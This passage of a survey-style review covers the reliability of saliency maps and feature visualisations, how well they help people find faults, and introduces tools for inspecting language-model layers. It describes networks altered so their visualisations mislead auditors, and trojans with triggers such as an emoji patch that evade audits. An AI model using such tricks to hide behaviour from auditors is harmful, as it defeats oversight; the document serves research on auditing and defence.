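| Gradient | Effect of a small change to the pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted activations of one layer | Map changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through each ReLU | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation times Grad-CAM | Almost no change |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Outline stays, signs change |
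| Integrated gradients | Average gradient between a blank image and the real one, times the pixel's change in value | Outline stays, signs change |

The mixed results for the last two methods come from multiplying by the input. For example, four pixels of a digit on a black background might have values of 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. If the trained network's gradients are 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, multiplying them by the pixel values gives a map of 0, 0, 0.36 and 0.16. Random weights might give gradients of −0.2, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.3, and a map of 0, 0, −0.45 and 0.24. The background is 0 in both maps, so a map that shows only the size of each value will highlight the digit whatever the network has learned. Showing positive and negative values in different colours would at least reveal that the third pixel's value has changed sign.

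In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros. The researchers concluded that methods which fail these tests are unsuitable for finding faults in a model.

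### Disagreement about the randomisation test

A map can also stay the same for a harmless reason. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, and even a random network may respond mainly to it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). They added shapes to images of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and neither map looked like that of a random network. The same happened with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, when only the espresso determined the label.

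On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a map has to depend on the model, but they doubt the test is strict enough to tell good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that the test's scoring favours noisy maps. A method scores well when its maps before and after randomisation have low similarity, and two maps of pure noise have almost none. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, so noise may account for part of their success.

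They also argue that an accurate map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. When they randomised only the upper layers of VGG-16, the lower layers still barely responded to grass or the surface of a lake, so a map would be right to mark those areas as unimportant both before and after. To compare methods, they blurred image regions in the order each map ranked them and measured how the network's confidence changed. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Five of the six researchers helped invent LRP, so they have an interest in this result, but anyone can check the argument about noise.

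These criticisms make the test a poor way to rank methods, but it is still useful for checking a single picture. If the heat map of an X-ray looks the same after every layer has received random weights, the assessor can't use that map as evidence of what the network learned, whether the cause is the method or an image with one conspicuous object. Even if the map does change, it could still be wrong.

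### Networks altered to show misleading pictures

Feature visualisations, the images built to excite a chosen unit, went without a comparable test for longer. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) first tested whether someone could deliberately make them misleading. They altered the image classifier Inception-V1 (also known as GoogLeNet) so that visualisations of units in its last layer showed whatever picture the researchers chose, including the Mona Lisa. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy. On 10,000 images from a different collection, the altered ResNet-50 gave the same answer as the original every time, and the altered Inception-V1 did so 99.5% of the time.

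Other researchers had proposed feature visualisation as a tool for auditing models. But a company could hide a bias from these pictures by altering its network before handing it to a regulator, and ordinary accuracy tests would reveal almost nothing. An auditor who knew the trick could look for it, but Geirhos and colleagues expect new tricks to replace the ones that auditors can detect, as happens with attacks and defences. They advise auditors who did not train the network not to rely on these pictures.

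### A check on an unaltered network

Most developers do not want to deceive anyone, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the ordinary Inception-V1. They chose units in the last layer because the purpose of each is known. The "cat" unit, for example, should respond to cats. If its picture explains how the network recognises cats, the picture and real photographs of cats should activate similar units in the earlier layers.

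For each layer, the researchers ranked the activations by size and measured how well the rankings for two images agreed. They put the result on a scale set by real photographs:

similarity = (*s*picture − *s*different) ÷ (*s*same − *s*different)

Here *s*picture is the average agreement between photographs of a class and the picture generated for that class. The other two values are the average agreement between two photographs of the same class and between two photographs of different classes. If photographs of cats agree with each other at 0.40, with photographs of other things at 0.20, and with the cat picture at 0.22, the similarity is 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 0.1. A good picture should score close to 1, at least in the layers that respond to parts of objects. The researchers used ten random classes with ten pictures each because they estimated that comparing photographs from all 1,000 classes would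 take about 1,800 years of computing.

The similarity was close to zero through the first two thirds of the network. The cat picture activated these layers about as differently from real cats as a photograph of a pizza would. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of agreement gave the same result.

Unfamiliar content alone does not explain the failure, unless the generated pictures are far stranger to the network than anything in NINCO, a collection of photographs that contains none of the ImageNet classes. Geirhos and colleagues found that, except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class matched each other much better than the generated pictures matched photographs of their class.

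The researchers conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one network, one way of making the pictures and ten classes. The check also compares whole layers, which may be too strict. A picture of only ears could correctly show part of what the cat unit responds to and still activate most other units differently from a photograph of a whole cat.

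Geirhos and colleagues point out that in other cases the check is too lenient. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What a maximum leaves open

A better optimiser would not solve the whole problem, because even a perfect feature visualisation gives only the input with the highest activation. Developers sometimes add the input with the lowest. Consider two units that look at a single pixel, with a brightness *x* between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

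unit A = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

unit B = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2*x*)

| Brightness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For both units, a black pixel gives the lowest activation and a white pixel the highest, so the same two pictures describe both. (Each unit has a flat stretch, but a very slight slope there would make the extremes unique without affecting the argument.) For a mid-grey pixel, unit A is off and unit B is fully on. A viewer who has only the pictures can do no better than guess an activation of 0.5, which is wrong by half the range for both units, because any other guess is further off for one of them.

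Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version. For any rule a viewer uses to predict a unit's activation from its extremes, and for any unit, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. The viewer can't even reliably tell whether an activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range. The theorem covers neural networks in general, and it also holds for units whose activation only rises as the pixels get brighter.

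Even if a unit is known to be linear, the images that give its lowest and highest values do not always determine its function. For example, take two pixels, each with value 0 for black and 1 for white. The functions *x*₁ and 1 − *x*₂ are both lowest when the first pixel is black and the second is white, and both highest when the colours are reversed. If both pixels are white, the first function gives 1 and the second gives 0.

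The pictures are fully informative if the activation is constant or a linear function of a single number, which is hardly ever true of a unit that takes an image as input. A known, tight limit on how fast the activation can change also helps. In the one-pixel example, if the activation can change by at most 0.1 when the brightness changes by 0.1, it can only get from 0 to 1 in a straight line, so the two extremes determine the whole function. If the activation can change twice as fast, units A and B are both possible again.

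Networks that resist attacks tend to have activations that change more slowly, but this did not prevent manipulation of their layer pictures. Geirhos and colleagues also altered the pictures of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and its accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

But a guarantee for every input is a very demanding standard, because it includes images of meaningless noise and a single bad input breaks it. The theorem doesn't rule out pictures that are right about most units on realistic photographs, which might be enough for an assessor. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often training produces units like those in their proof, though they point out that the functions involved are simple enough for a network to learn.

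They also found a preliminary sign that simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they adjusted real photographs to raise each unit's activation and measured the angle by which the gradient turned between the first steps. Units with smaller angles were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score. A different measure of simplicity, based on the whole optimisation path, showed no relationship with interpretability.

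### How well people predict activations

Experiments with people can show whether the pictures are useful for typical units and real photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants images that activate a channel of Inception-V1 very strongly or very weakly, and asked them which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly. The example images were feature visualisations in some trials and real photographs in others.

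Participants answered correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% of the time with real photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. The main experiment had only ten participants, but participants also did better with photographs in a second experiment, which had 23. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones.

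The new photographs were always among those that activated the channel most or least, so ordinary images would probably be harder to judge. Assessors want to know how a network handles real images, so a method that is less helpful for those has a practical disadvantage, even if testing with photographs could favour photographs as examples.

One argument for feature visualisation is that it isolates causes. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two activates a unit, while an optimised image should contain only what raises the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim with 323 online participants in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy they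 thought would activate the unit more.

| Examples shown | Correct, strong or weak photograph | Correct, covered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 82% | 67% |
| Real photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Both kinds together | – | 66–67% |

In the covering experiment, people scored about seven percentage points higher with feature visualisations than without any examples, and photographs helped just as much. Someone who always chose the copy whose main object was less covered would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. The covering square had a fixed size and could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, which limited how well anyone could do.

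Neither experiment contradicts the theorem, since people can do well on the units a network has even if misleading units are possible. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a similar experiment on nine networks. Neither larger networks nor more training data made units easier to interpret, and the latest networks seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

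### Using the pictures for exploration

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They advise combining it with other methods, including real examples. Olah and colleagues, who developed the method, likewise wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding", and they checked their own pictures against photographs.

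*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) suggests that exploration can work, using a case where scientists already know the answer. It studied a model that predicts human brain activity, and generated images that maximised the predicted activity of seven visual areas. From area V1 to area V4, the patterns became larger and more complex, as neuroscientists would expect. But the images for an area that responds to faces raised its predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. These images are exaggerated stimuli, and a viewer would be wrong to take them as typical.

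Researchers now commonly show several kinds of evidence together. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies feature visualisation to an image generator, shows each picture beside dataset examples and the results of strengthening the feature. It also notes that researchers still have no accepted measure of how interpretable a picture is. In the covering experiment, pictures and photographs together helped no more than either alone, so the main benefit of combining them is probably that researchers can notice when the two disagree.

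Photographs that activate a unit can also mislead readers about what it detects. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that a collection of photographs above some activation threshold tends to consist mostly of those that barely reached it. If 90% of photographs give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 3, then nine tenths of the photographs above a threshold of 0.9 have an activation of 1. Raising the threshold slightly, to 1.1, removes all of those, and the unit may then appear to detect something else.

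Zhou and colleagues avoid the threshold by giving each image *x* a weight that grows with its activation *a*(*x*):

new share of *x* ∝ original share × exp(β · *a*(*x*))

The number β (beta) sets how strongly the method favours high activations. The three groups in the example make up 67%, 18% and 15% of the new mixture with β = 1, and 62%, 19% and 19% with β = 1.1, so a small change in β has only a small effect. The researchers tested the method on the vision model DINOv3. They drew images from such a mixture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, so some details in the images may come from the generator.

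Real photographs pass the check by Geirhos and colleagues automatically, since the network processes them like any others. Most of the published evidence on newer ways of generating pictures doesn't come from this check. *Sparks of Explainability* presents MACO as a way to keep pictures within the space of natural images, but typical wave strengths alone don't make a picture natural. MACO also did much worse than VITAL in the recognition tests.

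VITAL might well do better on the check too, because it imitates the activations of real examples. That imitation would also make a good score weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that doesn't aim at similar activations. Görgün and colleagues use LRP to keep irrelevant background, such as the grass around a bird, out of their pictures of internal units, so those pictures also depend on LRP correctly identifying what is relevant. Asking people to predict how a unit responds when part of a photograph is covered would be a more independent test, because VITAL does not optimise for that.

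## Whether layer pictures help people find faults

A picture that describes a network imperfectly may still lead an engineer to a fault. This would be useful because accuracy tests miss many faults caused by spurious signals, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that test images often contain the same signals as training images, so a network that relies on them still gets a high score.

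### Three discoveries and how researchers confirmed them

In one early success, layer pictures led to a better network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined the design that Krizhevsky and colleagues had used to win the 2012 ImageNet competition. They ran photographs through the network, kept one activation in a layer and set the others in that layer to zero. They then passed that activation backwards through the earlier layers to produce a picture of the pattern that had caused it.

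The first layer detected very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The pictures of the second layer contained false patterns, which arise when a layer samples an image too coarsely. The first layer's grids of weights moved across the image four pixels at a time. At that spacing, stripes that repeat every five pixels look like stripes that repeat every 20. Zeiler and Fergus therefore halved the step to two pixels and shrank the grids from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7.

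The false patterns disappeared, and the share of validation images whose correct class was not among the network's five best guesses fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. The two changes may not explain the whole improvement, because Zeiler and Fergus had also added connections in later layers and limited the size of the weights.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" tested its layer pictures by sliding a grey square over photographs. When the square covered the part of a photograph that a channel's picture showed, the channel's activation dropped sharply. In a photograph of a car, however, the strongest channel responded to the lettering, while the network's answer depended most on the wheel. An accurate picture of that channel would have misled anyone who took it as the reason for the answer.

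Researchers call a model that relies on an unintended cue a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that recognised horses about equally well. Heat maps made with LRP showed that the neural network responded to the horse and rider, while the other classifier often responded to a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The researchers confirmed the fault by editing images. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added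 it to a photograph of a sports car, the classifier labelled the image "horse".

The classifier that relied on the tag was an older type of model, not a neural network, so this famous example is evidence for heat maps but not for pictures of a network's layers. The same study found a fault in the neural network. The researchers shrank the heat maps for each class and had a program group similar ones. For aeroplanes, one group had bright strips at the top and bottom. The network needed square images, so an earlier processing step had added these strips by copying pixels from the photograph's edge, which in aeroplane photographs is usually plain sky. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score considerably, and adding plain sky-blue strips to images without an aeroplane raised it. People had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes and missed the fault.

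The third discovery concerned the detection of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks for this task the way other teams had. The 408 positive images came from publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital, so the networks could use any difference between these sources as a shortcut. They did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain.

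Heat maps suggested why. Besides the lungs, they often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between positive and negative X-rays. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

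The test on Spanish X-rays had already shown that something was wrong, and the heat maps helped to identify the fault. Heat maps can also help to find shortcuts that an external test misses. The difference in patient position existed in the Spanish data too, so part of the model's remaining performance there may have come from the same shortcut.

In each case, researchers suspected a fault after looking at a picture, then ran an experiment to check. Published successes don't show how often engineers look at such pictures and miss a fault, so researchers have built networks with known faults to find out.

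### Twelve implanted trojans

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a hidden association between a trigger and a wrong output. They used three types of trojan, with four of each.

| Type | Example of a trigger | Resulting answer | Success rate of the four trojans |
|---|---|---|---|
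| Patch | Smiley emoji pasted into the image | Bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Style | Image redrawn with the texture of elephant skin | Ice cream | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork that happens to be in the photograph | Cicada | 31–43% |

To implant a patch or style trojan, the researchers altered one in 3,000 training images. For a natural feature trojan, they relabelled about one in 1,500 images without altering the images themselves. Together, these changes lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

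The researchers first tried 16 attribution tools on images that contained a patch trigger, and measured how well each heat map located the patch. Most tools did little or no better than an edge detector, which does not use the network. The test favoured the tools, because an auditor who does not know about a trojan is unlikely to have an image with its trigger.

Feature synthesis methods don't need such an image, because they build one from scratch. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own. The nine included feature visualisation and several ways of designing patches that push the network towards a chosen answer. One of the new methods looks for patches among real images. Nine groups of 100 people each saw one method's pictures and tried to pick each trojan's trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group saw the pictures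 from all nine methods, which brought the total to 1,000 participants.

No single method led people to the right trigger even half the time on average, and none worked for the style trojans. Combining all nine methods gave the best result, though the advantage was not statistically significant. Feature visualisation did poorly when the program built the image from waves, but was among the better methods when a small network drew the image. The technique used to build the image can therefore determine whether a viewer sees the trigger.

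Pictures of inner units helped less than pictures of the output unit for the wrong answer. The researchers chose the inner units by doubling the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer and taking the ten that raised the wrong answer's score most. They think the network recognises a trigger through a combination of units, and that many of the ten respond to other things. This is a problem for any audit that examines units one at a time.

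Even these modest results depended on help that a real auditor would lack. The programs made pictures for the answer the trojan was known to produce, and the participants had a list that included the correct trigger. An auditor would have to examine all 1,000 ImageNet classes and think of the possible triggers.

### Finding a signal without knowing what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user has no such help. Their example is an engineer who receives a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

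The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class with the signal, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched, whatever the signal or class.

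The researchers then compared heat maps using a visual similarity score, which is 1 for identical images. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The figures in the table are for networks that estimate age from hand X-rays. The "ideal map" marks only the tag. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
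|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: faulty network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm: sound network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| False alarm: sound and faulty networks, images with the tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Unknown signal: sound and faulty networks, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the faulty network relied on it (first row), but they also tended to mark it when the network ignored it (second row). For the dog photographs, the sound network's gradient maps were closer to the ideal map than the faulty network's (0.76 against 0.71). An engineer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the network uses it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was the signal.

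Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that the maps fail to reveal an unknown tag, but the numbers alone don't quite establish this. Three of the four are low, so the two networks' maps differed considerably even without a tag in the image. However, two sound networks trained from different starting weights would also produce somewhat different maps, and the table doesn't include that comparison. A difference also wouldn't tell the engineer what was wrong.

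The experiment with people is easier to interpret. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, TCAV results, or only the model's answers. TCAV estimates how much the model's answer depends on a concept the user names, such as "stripes". The table gives the median ratings.

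| Aid | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among participants who had no warning, those with any of the three aids were more hesitant about the faulty model than those who saw only its answers, but they did not reject it. Those shown influential training images were just as hesitant about the sound model. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint. TCAV probably helped more because it scores the suspected signal directly, whereas someone viewing a heat map has to notice the signal and decide that it doesn't belong.

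Knowing which signal to look for helps because a heat map can highlight only what is in the image. If a tag appears in 1% of X-rays, an engineer who looks at 20 random maps has an 82% chance of seeing none with a tag. An engineer who already suspects the tag can choose X-rays that have one, or add one to an X-ray, and make the map for the class they think the tag predicts.

Tracing an error back to the training data may sometimes avoid this problem. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training images. It often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM map of such an error could not reveal the cause, because the image had no patch. The researchers instead found the training image that had most influenced the answer and mapped which of its pixels were responsible. This map highlighted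 the patch. In this case the search started from an error, but a network might never make such an error if its spurious signal is always present in testing.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that some explanations may be effective. They first criticised the similarity measures. On a simple task, the measure for unknown signals gave 0.991 for ideal heat maps they had constructed and 0.996 for maps of random noise, so a reader could not tell from these figures that the first set was perfect and the second worthless.

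Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second network. For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the second network to tell faulty networks from sound ones, using explanations from 70 of each kind, and measured its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

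It was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps on one set of shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on the second. It was right 68% to 89% of the time with influential training images and 57% to 74% with a method that extracts concepts. On the second set of shapes, heat maps were almost as informative for images that had no signal and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see nothing obviously wrong in these maps.

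This shows that heat maps contain more information about faults than people can use. It is consistent with the finding that people failed to detect unknown signals, because the second network, unlike those people, had learned from explanations of many networks with exactly the fault it had to detect. An engineer with one network and no idea what might be wrong can't train such a detector. The result is more relevant to a company that repeatedly checks similar networks for a familiar problem, though the company would have to confirm that the method works on real photographs.

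### Comparing a suspect network with normal ones

An engineer who can't train a detector might at least compare a network's pictures with those of networks believed to be normal. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this idea on 24 abnormal versions of ResNet-50, with 12 normal ones for comparison. They calculated an anomaly score:

anomaly score = average distance to the normal networks' pictures ÷ average distance between the normal networks' own pictures

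If a suspect network's heat maps are on average 0.30 from the normal networks' maps, and the normal networks' maps are 0.20 from each other, the score is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. The denominator measures how much normal networks differ anyway, a comparison missing from the experiment with tags. A method detected an abnormal network if that network's average score over 50 images was higher than every normal network's.

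The researchers tested four kinds of heat map and one picture of a whole layer, called a caricature. A caricature is an image built to activate a layer in the same pattern as a given photograph, but more strongly. The table shows how many abnormal networks each method detected.

| Abnormality | Networks | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
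| Training on noisy, attacked or restyled images | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Trojan | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the networks in the first row also had noticeably lower accuracy, so an ordinary test would have caught them. The faults in the other rows are closer to what an audit is meant to find, and whether they were detected depended on the method. Caricatures detected every trojan but only one of the four networks trained with printed numbers, while integrated gradients did almost the reverse. An auditor who doesn't know the fault wouldn't know which method to choose.

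Denain and Steinhardt also checked whether the anomaly scores could pick out the images on which a network behaved abnormally. All four kinds of heat map did this almost perfectly for trojans, but most scores were little better than chance for a missing class. A difference in tasks could explain why Casper and colleagues, by contrast, found that heat maps struggled to mark a trigger. They needed a single map to point to the right place, while Denain and Steinhardt compared each map with those of 12 normal networks. A change from normal can be easy to measure even if a viewer would learn little from the map alone.

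In the main experiment, a program measured the distances, so nobody looked at the pictures. The method also requires normal networks of the same design, which a company that has just trained a large new model may not have.

### Newer tools and natural faults

A more recent tool is meant to reduce the need to know the fault in advance. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that labels a network's units automatically. It collects images that strongly activate each unit, crops them to the relevant part and passes them to a model such as CLIP, which turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. The program averages the images' lists to represent the unit. An engineer can then search for "ruler" and find the units whose images most resemble a ruler.

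To audit a network, the engineer lists the concepts it should and should not use. The tool then sorts the units into valid, spurious and unexpected, where unexpected units match neither list. An engineer who has no specific suspicion can start by examining the unexpected units. The participants in the tag experiment had no such list. Dreyer and colleagues report using the tool to compare a skin cancer classifier with a checklist that doctors use for melanoma, and to find units tied to spurious signals.

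The tool selects images from an existing dataset, so it can't show a trigger that never appears there. It also needs a labelling model that can recognise what the images show, which is less certain for X-rays than for everyday photographs. A unit may respond to several unrelated things, and their average may match none of them. Researchers would have to run an experiment like the one with 200 participants to establish whether the tool helps people find unknown faults.

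In another recent study, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heat maps gave sufficient information and made them trust the classification. A convincing map of a faulty network could score well on both. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) did ask people to mark spurious concepts, but first told them about networks that recognise wolves by the snow around them, so these people are closer to the participants who had a warning.

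Heat maps may also still raise false alarms. *Feature salience* (2026) argues, from experiments with watermarks and image lightness, that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is and not on how informative it is for the task. If so, a heat map may highlight a conspicuous hospital tag even if the network does not use it.

### Whether implanted faults are easier to find

The experiments with implanted faults are useful only if people would do about as well with natural ones. Implanted faults are easier to find in several respects. Casper and colleagues point out that trojans tend to create unusually strong associations. The patch triggers worked more than 90% of the time, whereas the COVID-19 networks seemed to combine evidence from the lungs with several shortcuts. Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their tests easy. Their normal networks differed only in the random numbers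 used in training, and half of the trojans were implanted by contaminating 30% to 50% of the training images. They argue that a method that fails such a test is clearly not sensitive enough, but that it could pass and still fail in practice.

Natural faults can also be subtle. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may leave slight traces all over an image. These would be more like the blurred background that every heat map method struggled with than like a tag in a corner.

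In other respects, natural faults are easier to find than trojans. A network learns a spurious signal only if it is common in the training data, so the signal usually appears in the images that an engineer examines. For example, one in five horse photographs had the copyright tag. A trojan's trigger may never appear in ordinary data, because the attacker wants to keep it hidden. A radiologist can also guess at natural shortcuts, such as side markers or the patient's position, but would have no reason to suspect that a smiley emoji makes a network answer "bullfrog".

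*DEXTER* (2025) shows how visible a natural fault can be. In a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, the five features in the second-to-last layer that were most active for "dog sled" were all spurious, according to an existing catalogue. Anyone who looked at pictures of these features would have had a good chance of noticing the fault. But researchers had already catalogued them, and nobody has a complete list of a network's natural faults, so nobody can count the faults that people miss.

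The poor results are therefore strong evidence about trojans and about signals that are hard to see, but weaker evidence about obvious shortcuts in the data. For such shortcuts, the group of aeroplane heat maps suggests that sorting the maps for a whole dataset works better than looking at a few. Casper and colleagues hesitate to dismiss a tool just for failing their test, which covers only 12 trojans and uses multiple-choice questions.

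An assessor can also measure how sensitive a particular audit is, which Denain and Steinhardt call "counterauditing". Someone plants faults in some copies of the network and gives these to the auditors along with unaltered copies, without saying which are which. If the auditors miss a hospital tag that determines 90% of the answers, it is little reassurance that they found nothing in the real network. If they find it, they have shown only that they can detect a fault of that kind and strength, so the planted faults should include subtle ones, such as a slight difference between scanners.

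## Examining the internal layers of language models

The tools for examining a language model's layers, which contain no image, differ from those used on models that analyse X-rays and photographs. Researchers also plant flaws in language models, then compare investigators who can look inside the model with those who can only talk to it.

### How text moves through a transformer

A transformer splits a text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. Every layer then calculates changes to each token's vector and adds them on:

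new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward update processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a separate set of weights for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, and the model converts these scores into probabilities as an image classifier does.

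Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and the vocabulary consists of "Paris", with weights (1, 0), and "London", with weights (0, 1). Halfway through the network, the vector is (1, 2). The remaining layers add (3, 0), so the final vector is (4, 2). The final scores are 4 for "Paris" and 2 for "London", which gives "Paris" a probability of 88%.

### Tools for reading the vectors

The logit lens applies the model's last step to a vector from an intermediate layer. In the example, the halfway scores are 1 for "Paris" and 2 for the other token, so "Paris" has a probability of only 27%, and an investigator can see that the later layers changed the answer. The method needs no training, but it can only express a vector as a list of likely next tokens. Its output may also be meaningless if an early layer stores information in a form that the last step can't decode.

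A linear probe looks for one property that the investigator chooses, such as whether a request is harmful. It is a small classifier, trained on the vectors *h* of labelled examples:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*)))

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the property is present, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*.

A sparse autoencoder finds its own properties. It rewrites a vector as a combination of "features" from a much longer list, with most of them at zero for any given token:

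*f* = max(0, *Wh* + *b*), *ĥ* = *Vf* + *c*

Training adjusts the weights *W* and *V* and the constants *b* and *c* to make the rebuilt vector *ĥ* close to *h* while keeping the sum of the features *f* small. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The preference for few features partly determines which features training finds. For example, a vector of (1.4, 1.4) could be 1.4 times a feature (1, 0) plus 1.4 times a feature (0, 1), or 2 times a feature (0.7, 0.7). The second description has the smaller sum (2 against 2.8), so training favours it, whether or not the model's later layers use the vector as a single feature.

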